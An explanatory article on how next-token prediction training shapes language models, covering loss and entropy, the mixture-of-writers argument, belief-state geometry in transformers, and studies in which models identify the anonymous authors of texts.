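# How predictive training objectives shape the capabilities of language models

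## What is a language model trained to do, and what did people expect of it?

A large language model is a neural network, a mathematical function that takes in text and returns a probability for everything that might come next. It has billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, and the largest models have more than a trillion. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on networks of this kind. They are first trained to guess how pieces of human writing continue, using text from a large part of the internet. People have disagreed for years about what such a simple-sounding task can produce. Many expected a mimic, or a machine that could at best match the writers it learned from. Whether they were right depends on the details of what the training rewards.

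### Tokens, pretraining and post-training

A model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Depending on the tokenizer, the program that splits the text, "walking" might be one token or two, "walk" and "ing". Each model has a fixed list of tokens. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (Scheibner, Smith and Bialek, 2025) uses a small open model, OLMo 2 1B, whose list has 100,278 tokens. On ordinary web text, its tokens are a little under five characters long on average. At every step, the model returns a probability for each token on the list, and these probabilities add up to 1.

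In next-token prediction, the network reads the start of a real document, such as "The capital of France is", and assigns a probability to each possible next token. The training program then adjusts the weights slightly to make the token that actually followed more probable. At the next position, the network predicts from the true text, even if it had given a different token the highest probability. The program processes many positions at once. Because the text supplies the answers, nobody has to label it, so models can be trained on enormous amounts of text. Meta trained Llama 3.2 1B, another small model that Scheibner and colleagues examined, on up to 9 trillion tokens.

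This phase is called pretraining, and a network with no other training is called a base model. A base model continues documents. If it is given a question, it may produce an answer or more questions, because some documents, such as exams, are lists of questions.

Post-training is whatever developers do after pretraining to turn a base model into an assistant or a problem solver. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) describes the usual approach as training on human-generated data and then fine-tuning on expert examples and human preferences. Developers also increasingly use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for how its output turns out. The remark that a model is "only predicting the next token" describes pretraining, but nearly everyone's experience is with models that have also been post-trained.

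### The loss

Training needs a single number that measures how bad the model's predictions are. That number is the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, averaged over all the tokens.

loss = −(1/n) × Σ log₂ q(actual next token, given the text so far)

Here q is the model's probability and n is the number of tokens. With base-2 logarithms, the loss is measured in bits. Suppose the model gave three successive tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their losses are 1, 2 and 3 bits, which average to 2 bits per token. Perplexity is 2 raised to the power of the average loss, here 2² = 4. This means that on average the model was as uncertain as someone choosing among four equally likely tokens. Confident mistakes produce large losses, such as about 10 bits for a token to which the model gave a probability of one in a thousand.

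No predictor can bring the loss on ordinary text down to zero, because what came before does not settle what comes next. Write p for the true probabilities of the next token given the text so far. The expected loss then splits in two:

expected loss = −Σ p log₂ p + Σ p log₂ (p/q)

The first term, the irreducible entropy, does not contain q, so improving the model cannot change it. The second term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true distribution and the model's. It is never negative, and it is zero only when q equals p. For example, when a fair coin is tossed, heads and tails each have a true probability of 1/2, and the irreducible entropy is 1 bit per toss. A model that gives heads a probability of 3/4 and tails 1/4 has a loss of about 0.42 bits on heads and 2 bits on tails, or 1.21 bits on average. Training can remove only the extra 0.21 bits. The objective therefore rewards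 accurate probabilities, and favouring a likely token more strongly than the evidence warrants does not reduce the average loss.

In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), long before today's language models, the mathematician Claude Shannon measured how well a person could predict text. The subject guessed an unfamiliar passage letter by letter, with the space counted as a 27th letter, and was told the correct letter after each wrong guess. The subject got 89 of 129 letters right, or 69%. Most of the errors came at the beginnings of words and syllables, where the text could continue in more ways. In another version, the subject kept guessing each letter until it was right. Of 102 symbols, 79 took one guess and 8 took more than five.

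Shannon saw that these guess numbers are an encoded copy of the passage. An identical twin of the subject, who would make the same guesses in the same order, could rebuild the text from the numbers alone. Most of the numbers are 1s, so they take few bits to store. A better guesser's numbers would take even fewer, so predicting text well amounts to compressing it well. Shannon used the frequencies of the guess numbers to derive upper and lower limits on the entropy of English. The limits were 4.03 and 3.19 bits per letter with no preceding letters in view, and fell to 1.3 and 0.6 with 100 preceding letters. These figures are rough because the samples came from one book, a biography of Thomas Jefferson, and the proof of the lower limit holds only for an ideal guesser.

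Scheibner and colleagues point out that developers now train language models essentially to do well at this guessing game. A model is also easier to score, because it outputs all its probabilities and researchers don't have to infer them from guesses. Scheibner's team ran four models over long stretches of text. With 100 characters of context, the loss per character was within Shannon's limits. It kept falling slowly out to about 10,000 characters, and on web text it showed no sign of levelling off. On poems, the loss was higher and did seem to level off. The irreducible entropy of English therefore depends on the kind of text and on how much of it the predictor has already read. Its exact value is unknown, because a model's loss gives only an upper bound.

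In the one model that the physicists trained themselves, predictions from short contexts came close to their final quality early in training, while predictions from long contexts improved much more slowly. This is a reason to interpret average loss cautiously, because a small drop late in training may come from relatively few tokens that require much of the preceding text, or a lot of knowledge, to predict.

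### From probabilities to text

A trained network returns probabilities for the next token, and a separate program picks one. Usually the program samples, which means it draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities. It then adds the token to the text and runs the network again on the longer text, repeating these steps to produce a whole essay. During pretraining the network predicted each token from text written by people, but now that text also includes tokens drawn earlier, some of them poor choices made by chance.

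Temperature is a setting that changes how the program samples the next token. The program raises each token's probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. At T = 1 the probabilities stay the same. If four tokens have probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, then at T = 1/2 the program squares them and rescales them to about 73%, 18%, 4.5% and 4.5%. As T approaches 0, the probability of the most likely token approaches 1. Temperature doesn't change the network's weights, so the same network can seem erratic at a high temperature and monotonous at a low one.

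*Entropy in Large Language Models* (Scharringhausen, 2026) compared model output with the Open American National Corpus, a large collection of written and spoken English, and found that the models' text has lower entropy per word. A network that matched the human distribution exactly would show no gap when sampled at temperature 1. Sampling at a lower temperature would reduce the entropy, and post-training could too.

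### What people expected

The best-known expectation is that a model trained this way learns only surface patterns. In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) described a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, guided by how those forms combine and without reference to meaning. They argued that a language model has no intent to convey anything, no model of the world and no model of its reader, and that it could not have acquired these because its training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener. On their account, readers supply the coherence of its output, because they build a partial model of the writer and of what the writer meant to convey, even when nobody meant anything.

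Bender repeated this view in a later lecture at Harvey Mudd College. According to The Student Life's *Emily Bender on AI as a ‘stochastic parrot’*, she compared asking a model a question to asking a Magic 8 ball, and said that when the output is correct, "that is just by chance". The comparison goes too far. A Magic 8 ball's replies have the same probabilities whatever the question, whereas a model's probabilities depend on the preceding text, and the loss measures how well they predict the next word or word piece. The comparison is still partly right, because the loss has no term for truth. Where people usually write something false, the objective rewards predicting the falsehood.

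In *Generative AI and the Future of Work*, written soon after GPT-4 came out in 2023, Frey and Osborne based an economic forecast on a similar view. They wrote that ChatGPT "simply recombines existing human writing". Their examples included a *Seinfeld* script in which a character orders a chicken salad and the audience laughs for no discernible reason. They also cited its advice, in the style of the King James Bible, for removing a peanut-butter sandwich from a video recorder, which was essentially to stick a knife in beside the sandwich. They suspected that such models could not get much better than those already available. That forecast failed, because later models far surpassed GPT-4. But developers had by then changed the training as well as scaling it up, so we can't infer from the failed forecast what prediction alone can do.

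Other people expected a model trained on everyone's writing to write like the typical contributor and give the typical contributor's answers. The mathematics does involve averaging, but over probabilities. If half of the writers use "colour" and half use "color", and nothing in the text so far shows which group the writer belongs to, the best prediction is 1/2 for each. Sampling then produces one spelling or the other, never a blend. Usually, though, the earlier text does contain clues about which group the writer belongs to.

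The human ceiling is the claim that a model trained on human text cannot exceed the people who wrote it. *Is GPT-N bounded by human capabilities?* attributes the claim to an acquaintance, who dropped it within minutes, and fills in the reasoning behind it. A network could predict internet text simply by modelling the humans who write it. Humans do not know the genome of the next pandemic virus, so the genome is not in the text and the network does not need it to predict the text. The same applies to proofs of theorems that are beyond human mathematicians. Silver and Sutton, both prominent in reinforcement learning, hold a more careful version of the claim. They grant that imitation can reproduce many human abilities "to a competent level", but think that imitation alone probably cannot reach superhuman intelligence across many important topics, because new theorems and scientific breakthroughs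 lie outside existing human data.

A milder forecast was based on image classifiers. A network trained on photographs that people have labelled is cheaper than the labellers and also more consistent, because people make different mistakes and the most common answer is often better than a randomly chosen person's. In the same way, a language model might become slightly better than the typical writer without becoming vastly better than people at anything.

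Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, argued that people who expect a human-level ceiling misunderstand the task. In his view, predicting a writer's next word can take more intelligence than writing it, so the objective keeps rewarding improvement beyond the human level.

Much of this dispute fails to separate what the objective rewards, what a trained network has learned, and what the network shows when someone uses it. Commenters on Yudkowsky's essay objected that training a network on prediction does not settle what kind of thing it becomes, and that the lowest possible loss is little guide to the loss a particular network will reach. Scott Alexander makes a related argument against the parrot view in Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*. Evolution selected humans for survival and reproduction, yet a person doing arithmetic is thinking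 about neither. Alexander also cites a study in which researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude predicts where a line of text will break. They found that the network represents features such as the position in the line as points along curves in a six-dimensional space, and compares them by rotating the curves. This is very different from using a table of which token tends to follow which. The analogy with evolution shows that a network rewarded for prediction does not necessarily contain only surface statistics, but establishing that a given network has a model of the world takes experiments on the network itself.

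A network's outputs don't always show what it has learned. Suppose a base model assigns a probability of 30% to the right answer to a question and 40% to a common mistake. It will make the mistake every time at temperature 0, but it will answer correctly about three times in ten at temperature 1. A different prompt or some post-training may make the right answer the most likely one. Someone who tested the model only at temperature 0 would conclude that it had never learned the answer.

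## Why does predicting text reward a model of the writer?

Much of what determines the next word of a document is not stated in the text. A British lawyer and a Texan teenager would continue the same half-sentence differently. Statisticians call an unstated influence, such as the writer's identity, a latent variable. A predictor that can identify the writer gets a lower loss, even though the loss contains no term for doing so, and a simple model of text shows how much lower.

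### Text as a mixture of writers

Suppose that each document has one writer, and that we know how common each writer is in the training data. The best prediction of the next token is then a weighted average over all the writers:

P(next token | text so far) = Σ P(writer | text so far) × P(next token | writer, text so far)

The first factor is the probability that a particular person is writing, given the text so far. The second is the probability that this person would use the token next.

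Suppose two writers, A and B, are equally likely to have written a document. Where either "while" or "whilst" would fit, A chooses "whilst" 80% of the time and B 10% of the time. At the first such place, the best prediction for "whilst" is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1, or 45%. Once the word is known, Bayes' rule multiplies each writer's probability by the probability of that word under that writer, and rescales the results to add up to 1. If the word is "whilst", the odds become 8 to 1 in favour of A, or a probability of 89%. The best prediction for "whilst" at the next such place is then 0.89 × 0.8 + 0.11 × 0.1, or 72%. If the first word is "while" instead, the probability of A falls to 18% and the next prediction to 23%.

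The average over all writers is the best prediction only until the text contains clues about its writer, so the loss doesn't reward imitating the typical one.

The same equation applies to anything else that stays fixed through a document, such as its genre or setting. Kong, Dexheimer and Schmidt-Hieber (2026), in *Generalization Bounds for Transformer-Based Next-Token Prediction in a Language Model*, give the example of a story about friends who meet in a bar and order a drink. The words "and ordered a" could lead to "three course menu", but the bar makes "beer" more likely. In their mathematical model of text, each token's score has one part that is the same in all documents and another that depends on the current document's hidden context. A predictor can learn the shared part from the whole training collection, but must infer the hidden context from the document it is reading. The paper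 proves an upper limit on the error of a transformer, the type of network behind most large language models, when it learns from such text.

### The cost of not knowing the writer

How much does a predictor lose by having to work out who is writing? Compare the mixture predictor above with an informed predictor that knows from the start that the writer is A. Multiplying a predictor's probabilities for all the tokens in a document gives its probability for the document as a whole. For the mixture predictor, this is

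M(document) = Σ P(writer) × P(document | writer)

No term in this sum is negative, so the sum is at least as large as the term for A. Taking logarithms and reversing the signs gives

−log₂ M(document) ≤ −log₂ P(document | A) + log₂(1/P(A))

The left side is the mixture predictor's total loss on the document, and the first term on the right is the informed predictor's. Not knowing the writer therefore adds at most log₂(1/P(A)) bits to the total loss, however long the document is. P(A) is A's prior probability, before any text has appeared.

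In the example the prior is 1/2, so the limit is 1 bit. If A uses "whilst" at the first two opportunities, the mixture predictor's loss is 0.83 bits higher than the informed predictor's on the first and 0.15 bits higher on the second. The total is 0.98 bits, so the gap can grow by only about 0.02 bits more. For a writer with a prior of one in a million, the limit is about 20 bits.

A predictor that ignores the writer has no such limit on its extra loss. If it keeps giving "whilst" a 45% probability, it loses an average of 0.37 extra bits every time A chooses between the two words. Most tokens depend much less on who is writing, but even an average of 0.05 extra bits per token adds up to 50 bits in 1,000 tokens and 500 bits in 10,000. At that rate, ignoring the one-in-a-million writer adds more loss than identifying them after about 400 tokens.

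The bound assumes that the predictor has an accurate model of each writer and applies Bayes' rule exactly. Loss is higher for a writer who is missing from the mixture, because the predictor has to use the nearest match and keeps making small errors. But a network doesn't need a million separate profiles, because writers share dialects, professions and opinions, and a new writer may be a familiar combination of these.

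The calculation also gives a reason to expect in-context learning, in which a model improves as it reads without any change to its weights. Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues (2025), in *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning*, argue that this follows predictably from ordinary pretraining, especially when the training text comes from several sources but each document comes from only one. Their theory predicts how the loss falls as the context grows, and they confirmed it on artificial data. They also showed mathematically that how well a model does on a task in context depends on the whole range of tasks in its pretraining. The bound above is a simple case of this, since a rarer kind of writer can take more bits to identify.

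### Belief states

In the example, the mixture predictor gives A a probability of 64% after processing "whilst" and "while" in either order, so it can discard the order and keep only the probability. The probabilities that a predictor gives to the values of a latent variable make up its belief state, a technical term that doesn't imply that a network holds beliefs as people do. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) defines a belief state more generally, as any summary of the text so far that is as useful as the full text for predicting everything that follows.

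Latent variables can also change partway through a document, for example when a story moves from narration to dialogue. The standard mathematical model of this is a hidden Markov model, which moves at random between hidden states and emits a token at each step with probabilities that depend on the states. The process is in only one state at a time, but an observer sees only the tokens and so has to track the probability of every state.

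*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) tested whether next-token training produces belief states in a transformer. The main experiment used a process called Mess3, which has three hidden states and three tokens, one matched to each state. At every step, the process has a 90% chance of staying in its current state and a 5% chance of moving to each of the others. It then emits the token that matches the resulting state 85% of the time, and each of the other tokens 7.5% of the time.

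An ideal observer starts with a probability of 1/3 for each state. If the first token matches state 1, the probabilities become 85%, 7.5% and 7.5%. A second token of the same kind raises the probability of state 1 to about 97%. If the second token matches state 2 instead, the probabilities become about 36%, 59% and 5%.

Three probabilities that add up to 1 can be plotted as a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one state and the centre represents complete uncertainty. When Shai and colleagues plotted the ideal observer's probabilities for the three states after each possible token sequence, the points formed a fractal, a pattern that contains smaller, warped copies of itself. This gave them a detailed prediction to test, and a network would be very unlikely to contain the pattern by accident.

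The researchers trained a small transformer to predict the next token of Mess3 sequences, and gave it no information about the hidden states. It had four layers and read up to ten tokens at a time. At each position, a transformer has a list of numbers, called the residual stream, that every layer reads and adds to. This transformer's list had 64 numbers. The researchers ran every possible sequence through the trained network and recorded these numbers after the last layer. They used linear regression to find the weighted sums of the 64 numbers that best matched the ideal observer's three probabilities. When plotted in the triangle, the results closely resembled the predicted fractal.

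Regression on 64 numbers could produce a good fit by chance, so the team ran several checks. They fitted the regression on 20% of the inputs and tested it on the other 80%, and the error was similar. When they shuffled the data so that each sequence had the wrong probabilities, the regression put every point near the centre of the triangle. The fractal also emerged gradually during training, and the fit improved as the loss fell.

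Their other experiment tested whether a network keeps information that doesn't help predict the very next token. It used a process that emits two random bits, then a third bit that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match, and then starts again. An observer that knows its place in the cycle can't use the first bit to predict the second, but has to remember it to predict the third. An observer that doesn't know where the cycle starts can be in any of 36 belief states, many of which give the same prediction for the next token.

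The trained transformer kept them apart. Distances between its internal states closely matched distances between the ideal belief states, with an R² of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit. The match with distances between next-token predictions was much worse, at 0.31. The researchers found the belief states only when they combined the activations of all the layers. So a network scored on next-token prediction can still learn to keep information for much later tokens.

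Shai and colleagues suggest that different people in the training data are like separate hidden processes, so a predictor has to infer both who is writing and what state that person's text is currently in. Their experiments were far simpler, with three to five hidden states and two or three tokens. They showed that the probabilities are present in the network, but did not test whether the network calculates them by something like Bayes' rule.

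### How attention builds a belief state

Bayesian updating goes through a text in order, because each new belief state depends on the one before. A transformer instead processes all positions at the same time and combines information from them through attention, which takes a weighted sum of contributions from earlier tokens. *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025) explains how one-layer transformers trained on versions of Mess3 deal with this mismatch.

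They found that attention calculates an approximation:

approximate belief = π + Σ [P(current state | one earlier token) − π]

Here π is the list of probabilities before any tokens have appeared, and the sum runs over all the tokens so far. Each token adds its own correction, calculated as if that token were the only evidence. Older tokens count for less, because the hidden state has had more time to change. In one version of the process, a token's influence is multiplied by 0.55 at each step, so about 5% is left after five steps.

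This sum doesn't account for how the tokens' evidence combines, so it gives a different fractal from the correct one. The next part of the network, which processes each position separately, turns this approximation into something close to the correct fractal.

The theory also predicted when this method would fail. If the hidden state changes often enough, the influence of a token has to alternate between positive and negative as it gets older. Attention weights can't be negative, so a single attention head can't produce the alternation. Transformers with one head did perform worse on these processes. With two heads, one supplied the positive corrections and the other the negative ones, and the network learned the predicted solution. This result is stronger evidence than a good regression fit, because it explains how the network arrives at the probabilities. The theory's predictions were most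 accurate when the tokens were moderately informative about the hidden state.

### Do belief states appear in more natural text?

Nobody can list the true latent variables of English, so researchers can't calculate the ideal belief state for an ordinary web page. Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, got around this by adding an artificial variable to ordinary text. While the language model Gemma-2-2B wrote, Jerpelea pushed its internal activity in one of eight directions, each of which slightly changed its choice of words. A random process with eight states arranged in a ring chose the direction. At each token, the process had a 95% chance of staying in the same state and otherwise moved to a neighbouring one. Jerpelea then trained a new, smaller model from scratch on 400,000 of these documents.

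An ideal observer with full knowledge of Gemma and of the random process could identify the current state 76% of the time. A linear read-out from the new model was right 58% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing, and it matched the ideal observer's probabilities with an R² of 0.49. Jerpelea also trained a model on text in which the state could jump to any of the other seven, and its read-out had an R² of 0.41 on the same documents. The difference disappeared in the part of each document before the first change of state, where knowing about the ring doesn't help. The new model had therefore learned something about how the hidden variable moves, as well as which words go with each state. But it was still well short of the ideal observer, on a signal that Jerpelea estimated at about 0.07 to 0.14 bits per token.

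In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) searched for belief states in Gemma-2-9B, a larger model trained on real text. With no list of latent variables to check against, Levinson looked for groups of internal features whose activity formed a triangle or a similar shape with more corners, and found 13 good candidates. A group could form such a shape without representing a mixture of possibilities, so Levinson tested whether a position within the shape predicted next-token probabilities better than any one feature could. Five of the 13 groups passed at least one version of this test, and none of three randomly assembled groups did.

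Levinson also pushed the model's activity towards particular corners to see if the text changed as expected. Only one group passed both this test and the prediction test. Its corners seemed to correspond to writing in the first, second and third person. That group passed the prediction test only near the corners, where one possibility dominates, and not in the middle, where a mixture would matter most. Levinson calls the evidence preliminary, and it is much weaker than the evidence from artificial data.

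### Agent models and simulators

Belief states describe how a predictor could track a latent variable, but not which variables it learns from human writing. Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, proposes that these variables include the writer's beliefs, desires and intentions. People write to achieve something, and their goals and beliefs affect the words they use. Andreas argues that language models sometimes infer partial, approximate representations of such mental states, either in the writer or in people the text mentions. These representations then influence what the model generates, much as a writer's own mental states influence the writing.

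Suppose a document contains the words "The best evidence that rutabagas are sentient is that". Few writers think rutabagas are sentient. To predict what comes next, it helps to know what else the few who do are likely to believe.

Andreas illustrated the claims with an imaginary encyclopedia. A third of its authors believe one set of propositions, a third believe another, and a third believe both sets, including any contradictions between them. Each article lists ten propositions that its single author believes. Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 articles without saying who wrote which. A simple classifier could then identify the type of author with 98% accuracy from the network's internal state halfway through a new article. When Andreas set the network's starting state to the average for the first type of author, the network produced that type's propositions 89% of the time, which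 shows that it uses the information about author type. Because the encyclopedia contradicts itself, the network as a whole has no consistent set of beliefs, but it can write consistently as one author.

Andreas also describes a 2017 experiment by Radford and colleagues, who trained a network on 82 million Amazon product reviews without their star ratings. One unit in the network tracked whether a review was favourable, and it predicted whether ratings were high or low with 92% accuracy. When the researchers fixed the unit at a high or low value, the network wrote positive or negative reviews. This is direct evidence that the network represented one simple attitude of the writer, but the evidence on goals is less direct. In a test built around common misconceptions, models given an ordinary prompt answered about 38% of questions truthfully. The figure rose to 58% when the prompt attributed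 the answers to a careful "Professor Smith", and fell below 20% after a prompt full of conspiracy theories. Neither prompt contained any facts about the test questions. The models may have inferred what the supposed author wanted, or they may have associated a scholarly style with accurate statements.

These were early models and narrow tests, and Andreas did not claim that language models have a full picture of anyone's mind. In one of the paper's examples, a version of GPT-3 continued "I never ate grilled cheese before my mother died" by describing a childhood in which the mother always made it. Recognising individual authors is a more demanding test for current models.

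Another account, popular among AI safety researchers since 2022, describes a trained predictor as a simulator. It compares the network to the laws of physics, and the characters in its text to objects that obey those laws. The network supplies a rule for what text comes next, and applying that rule repeatedly through sampling can produce a character who argues, plans or makes mistakes. If one character gives a wrong answer, a different prompt might still produce a better-informed character.

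The two accounts mostly agree, but Andreas focuses on what the network infers about an author, while the simulator account focuses on what happens when the network generates text over many steps. That text may include several characters who want different things, or no character at all, as in a list of dates. The simulator account also warns against assuming that the network shares the goals of the characters it produces. A network can predict generous people and cruel people equally well, because the loss rewards accuracy about both.

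The word "simulator" can mislead, however. Generating text is a simulation in the sense that each step produces a new state of the text from the previous one. This doesn't mean that the network contains and runs a working copy of a writer's mind, since it might use shortcuts that give similar predictions. Yudkowsky raises a different objection, that predicting people can require abilities those people lack.

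### From rewarded to required

The mixture argument shows that the loss rewards information about the writer. How far does it support the stronger conclusion, which some people draw, that any good predictor must contain a model of the writer?

Even an ideal predictor only needs to distinguish between writers whose texts would differ. It doesn't need to represent a writer's eye colour or childhood unless these affect the words. A difference that rarely affects the words may improve predictions very little, and a network of limited size may do better to use its capacity for something else.

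The loss also doesn't determine what form the information takes. Shai and colleagues mention a transformer whose weights someone chose by hand to solve their three-bit task perfectly. Linear regression can't recover the belief states from its activations, though it could from the trained network's. Training therefore tends to produce the simple geometry that Shai's team found, but perfect prediction doesn't require it. The data can also be described in more than one way. Infinitely many hidden Markov models can generate the same sequences with the same probabilities, and Kong and colleagues note that different combinations of shared structure and document context can give identical predictions in their model. We therefore can't identify the true description from predictive success alone.

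Real networks also stop short of the lowest possible loss. For natural language, a complete list of probabilities would have far more entries than the residual stream has dimensions, so a network would have to compress it. One way is to track each variable separately. If dialect, mood and topic each have ten possible values, a list covering every combination needs 1,000 probabilities, but three separate lists need only 30. Jerpelea describes later work by Shai's group, in which transformers trained on several hidden processes at once kept a separate belief state for each. In ordinary text the variables are rarely independent, so separate lists would lose some information.

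Even a perfect predictor might not be able to recover what a writer had in mind. Whether data are enough to determine a hidden variable is known as the problem of identifiability. Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, proved a positive result for a model of text in which hidden concepts, such as topic or sentiment, generate the words. Under certain conditions, a network that predicts the next token perfectly has internal representations of approximately this form:

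representation ≈ A × [log P(concepts | text so far)] + b

The bracket is a list with one entry for every possible combination of concepts. A is a fixed matrix that forms weighted sums of these entries, and b is a constant. So the network represents how probable the hidden concepts are, although A may mix this information together. This requires, among other things, that the network's output weights for different tokens are varied enough and that the text, including the next token, almost determines what the concepts are.

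The result doesn't guarantee that anyone can read off each concept. Twenty yes-or-no concepts have about a million combinations, far more than the few thousand numbers in a typical representation, so A can't preserve them all without further structure. In simulations, Liu and colleagues recovered the concepts more accurately when there were more observed variables. They also tested the Llama and Pythia families of language models on 27 simple contrasts, like the one between "men" and "women", and the directions that separated the pairs in the networks fitted the theory. These contrasts are visible in the words themselves, but Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a speaker's intent or tone may not be.

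If an honest reviewer and a paid one would write exactly the same praise, reading the review does not change the probability that either wrote it. More training on such reviews would not help a model tell the two apart, because knowing who wrote the text would not improve its prediction of any token. If the paid reviewer mentions the brand name slightly more often, the text provides some evidence of who wrote it, and a model can lower its loss by using that evidence.

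## Do trained models recognise and imitate individual writers?

Most pairs of writers differ far more than the honest reviewer and the paid one do. They prefer different words, punctuate differently and write about different things. The mixture argument implies that a network can lower its loss by learning these habits. Researchers can test whether large networks have learned them by asking a model who wrote an unsigned text, or by asking it to write as a particular person would.

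### What an author's habits are worth in bits

Stropkay, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Stylometric Application of Large Language Models*, measured the differences between authors as differences in loss. They chose eight novelists, including Jane Austen, Charles Dickens and Mark Twain, and trained a separate small network from scratch on about 643,000 tokens of each one's books. They then tested all eight networks on books held back from training. They repeated the procedure ten times with different samples, and every time, the network with the lowest loss on each author's held-out books was the one trained on that author's other books.

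Choosing the network with the lowest loss is an application of Bayes' rule, with each network supplying one writer's term in the mixture equation. If authors A and B are equally likely beforehand, then

odds of A over B = 2^(total loss of B's network − total loss of A's network)

with both losses in bits. A difference of only 0.01 bits per token comes to about 10 bits over 1,024 tokens, or odds of roughly 1,200 to 1. Real networks aren't accurate enough for anyone to take such odds at face value, but the formula shows why longer texts are easier to attribute.

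The method also supports the view, now accepted by scholars, that Ruth Plumly Thompson wrote the fifteenth Oz book, which first appeared under L. Frank Baum's name. The network trained on Thompson's Oz books predicted its text better than the one trained on Baum's. Each network also predicted its own author's non-Oz book better than the other network did, so the networks had learned more than which characters each author wrote about.

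To see which habits mattered, Stropkay and colleagues retrained the networks on altered texts. When the team replaced every function word, such as "the" or "of", with a placeholder, the networks still reliably distinguished six of the eight authors. The number fell to five when only the function words were left, and to three when the team replaced every word with its part of speech. Vocabulary and function words both carry information about the author, and parts of speech alone carry less.

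This test was easy because it used whole books and had only eight possible authors. A large language model has to represent an enormous number of writers in one set of weights, and may get only a page of text.

### Naming the author of a single text

By 2024 there were informal signs that large models could recognise individual writers. GPT-4's base model named the pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen as the author of newly written forum comments. The public chat version could do this too, so post-training had not removed the ability. In another trial that year, GPT-3.5 inferred characteristics such as gender from people's essays. GPT-4 did only about as well, possibly because developers had trained both models to avoid such judgements.

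Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) ran a far larger test, published in December as *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*. They gave each model one text and asked for the author's name, a confidence level and an explanation. The model had no web access, tools, list of candidates or other writing samples, so any name it gave had to come from the text and what it had learned in training.

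Most of the 18,677 texts were peer reviews, the anonymous assessments that researchers write of each other's papers. One member of the team had been programme co-chair of ICML 2020, a large machine-learning conference, and had access to 15,136 reviews by 3,342 people. Neither the reviews nor the reviewers' names had ever been public. The co-chair ran this part of the study alone, with approval from a university ethics board, and reported only totals.

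Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's newest public model, named the right reviewer for 55% of these reviews, or 50% if only exact name matches counted. Anthropic's slightly older Claude Opus 5.5 reached 49%, Google's Gemini 4 Argon 38% and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol 22%. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a model with public weights, reached 5%. A random pick from the full list of reviewers would be right about 0.03% of the time.

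Fable 5.2's accuracy varied widely with the kind of text:

| Texts | Share with the right name |
|---|---|
| Unpublished ICML 2020 reviews | 55% |
| Other unpublished reviews, by six people | 56% |
| Published reviews from Nature Portfolio journals | 78% |
| New papers on language processing (any co-author counts) | 46% |
| New Reddit comments (username) | 31% |

Fable 5.2 also named the author more often when the text was longer. It did so for 14% of short stories and novel excerpts under 500 words and 43% of those over 4,000.

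A model could score well on such a test by having memorised the texts with their authors' names. That can't explain the ICML result, because nobody had published the link between reviews and reviewers. For the public texts, the team used only writing that appeared after 22 September 2026, when Anthropic released Opus 5.5, so that model can't have been trained on any of it. Opus 5.5 still named the writer of 17% of the Reddit comments and a co-author of 43% of the papers that did not seem to be AI-written. The safeguard is weaker for Fable 5.2, which came out about ten days after the team finished collecting, but its stated knowledge cutoff is June 2026.

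The models' stated confidence was informative. On the public texts, Fable 5.2 stated an average confidence of 17% but was right 27% of the time, so it understated its accuracy. It was right 87% of the time on the quarter of texts where it stated a confidence of 25% or more. Only 0.3% of all its answers gave a wrong name with at least 80% confidence, compared with 5.1% for DeepSeek's model. Models generate their stated confidence as text, so it need not match any probability inside the network.

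Repeated runs gave similar results. Desai and colleagues asked Fable 5.2 five times who wrote each Reddit comment. It was right every time for 25% of the comments and wrong every time for 63%, but it gave the same name all five times for only 33%. Most of the variation was therefore between different wrong names, as one would expect if the model had no strong candidate and was choosing among many weak ones.

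### Style or subject matter?

A reader can recognise a writer by how they write or by what they write about. Both kinds of clue help a model reduce its loss, so high accuracy at identifying writers doesn't by itself show that the model has learned anyone's style.

Some clues to a writer's identity are unrelated to style, such as reviewers citing their own papers. Fable 5.2 named 80% of the published reviewers who did this and 17% of the others. But only 106 of the 1,559 published reviews contained such a citation, so self-citation accounts for a small part of the results.

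Desai and colleagues tested how well a model could identify authors from knowledge of their field, using 34 new papers that appeared to be written by people. When they gave Opus 5.5 five keywords for each paper and asked it to name two researchers who worked on the problem, it named a co-author for 12% of the papers. This rose to 53% with the title and abstract, and to 76% with the full text and the usual question about who wrote it. The broad topic alone is clearly not enough to explain the full-text result. The rise from 53% to 76% is harder to interpret, because a full paper contains more of its author's style but also more detail about the research and more references.

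To separate the effects of style and content, the team also had Gemini 4 Argon rewrite texts to hide the author's style while keeping the content. On the unpublished reviews by the six volunteers, the accuracy of Opus 5.5 and Argon fell from about 41% to 15%. On papers, Opus 5.5's accuracy fell only from 35% to 31%. The wording of a review seems to reveal a good deal about who wrote it, whereas a research paper's content can identify its authors even after paraphrasing. Paraphrasing can also blur small details of content, so the drop for reviews may overstate the role of style.

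In April 2026, the journalist Kelsey Piper tested whether language models could identify her from her writing, and described the results in The Argument's *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*. Claude Opus 4.7 named her from 125 words of an unpublished draft of a political column. Her usual subjects may have given her away, but it also named her from a school progress report, part of a fantasy novel and a film review, a genre she had never published in. It also recognised a college application essay she had written 15 years earlier, though the essay's subject, competitive debating, may have helped. Other companies' models usually suggested different writers. One person's drafts can't establish how often this happens, but topic alone is unlikely to explain correct guesses across so many genres.

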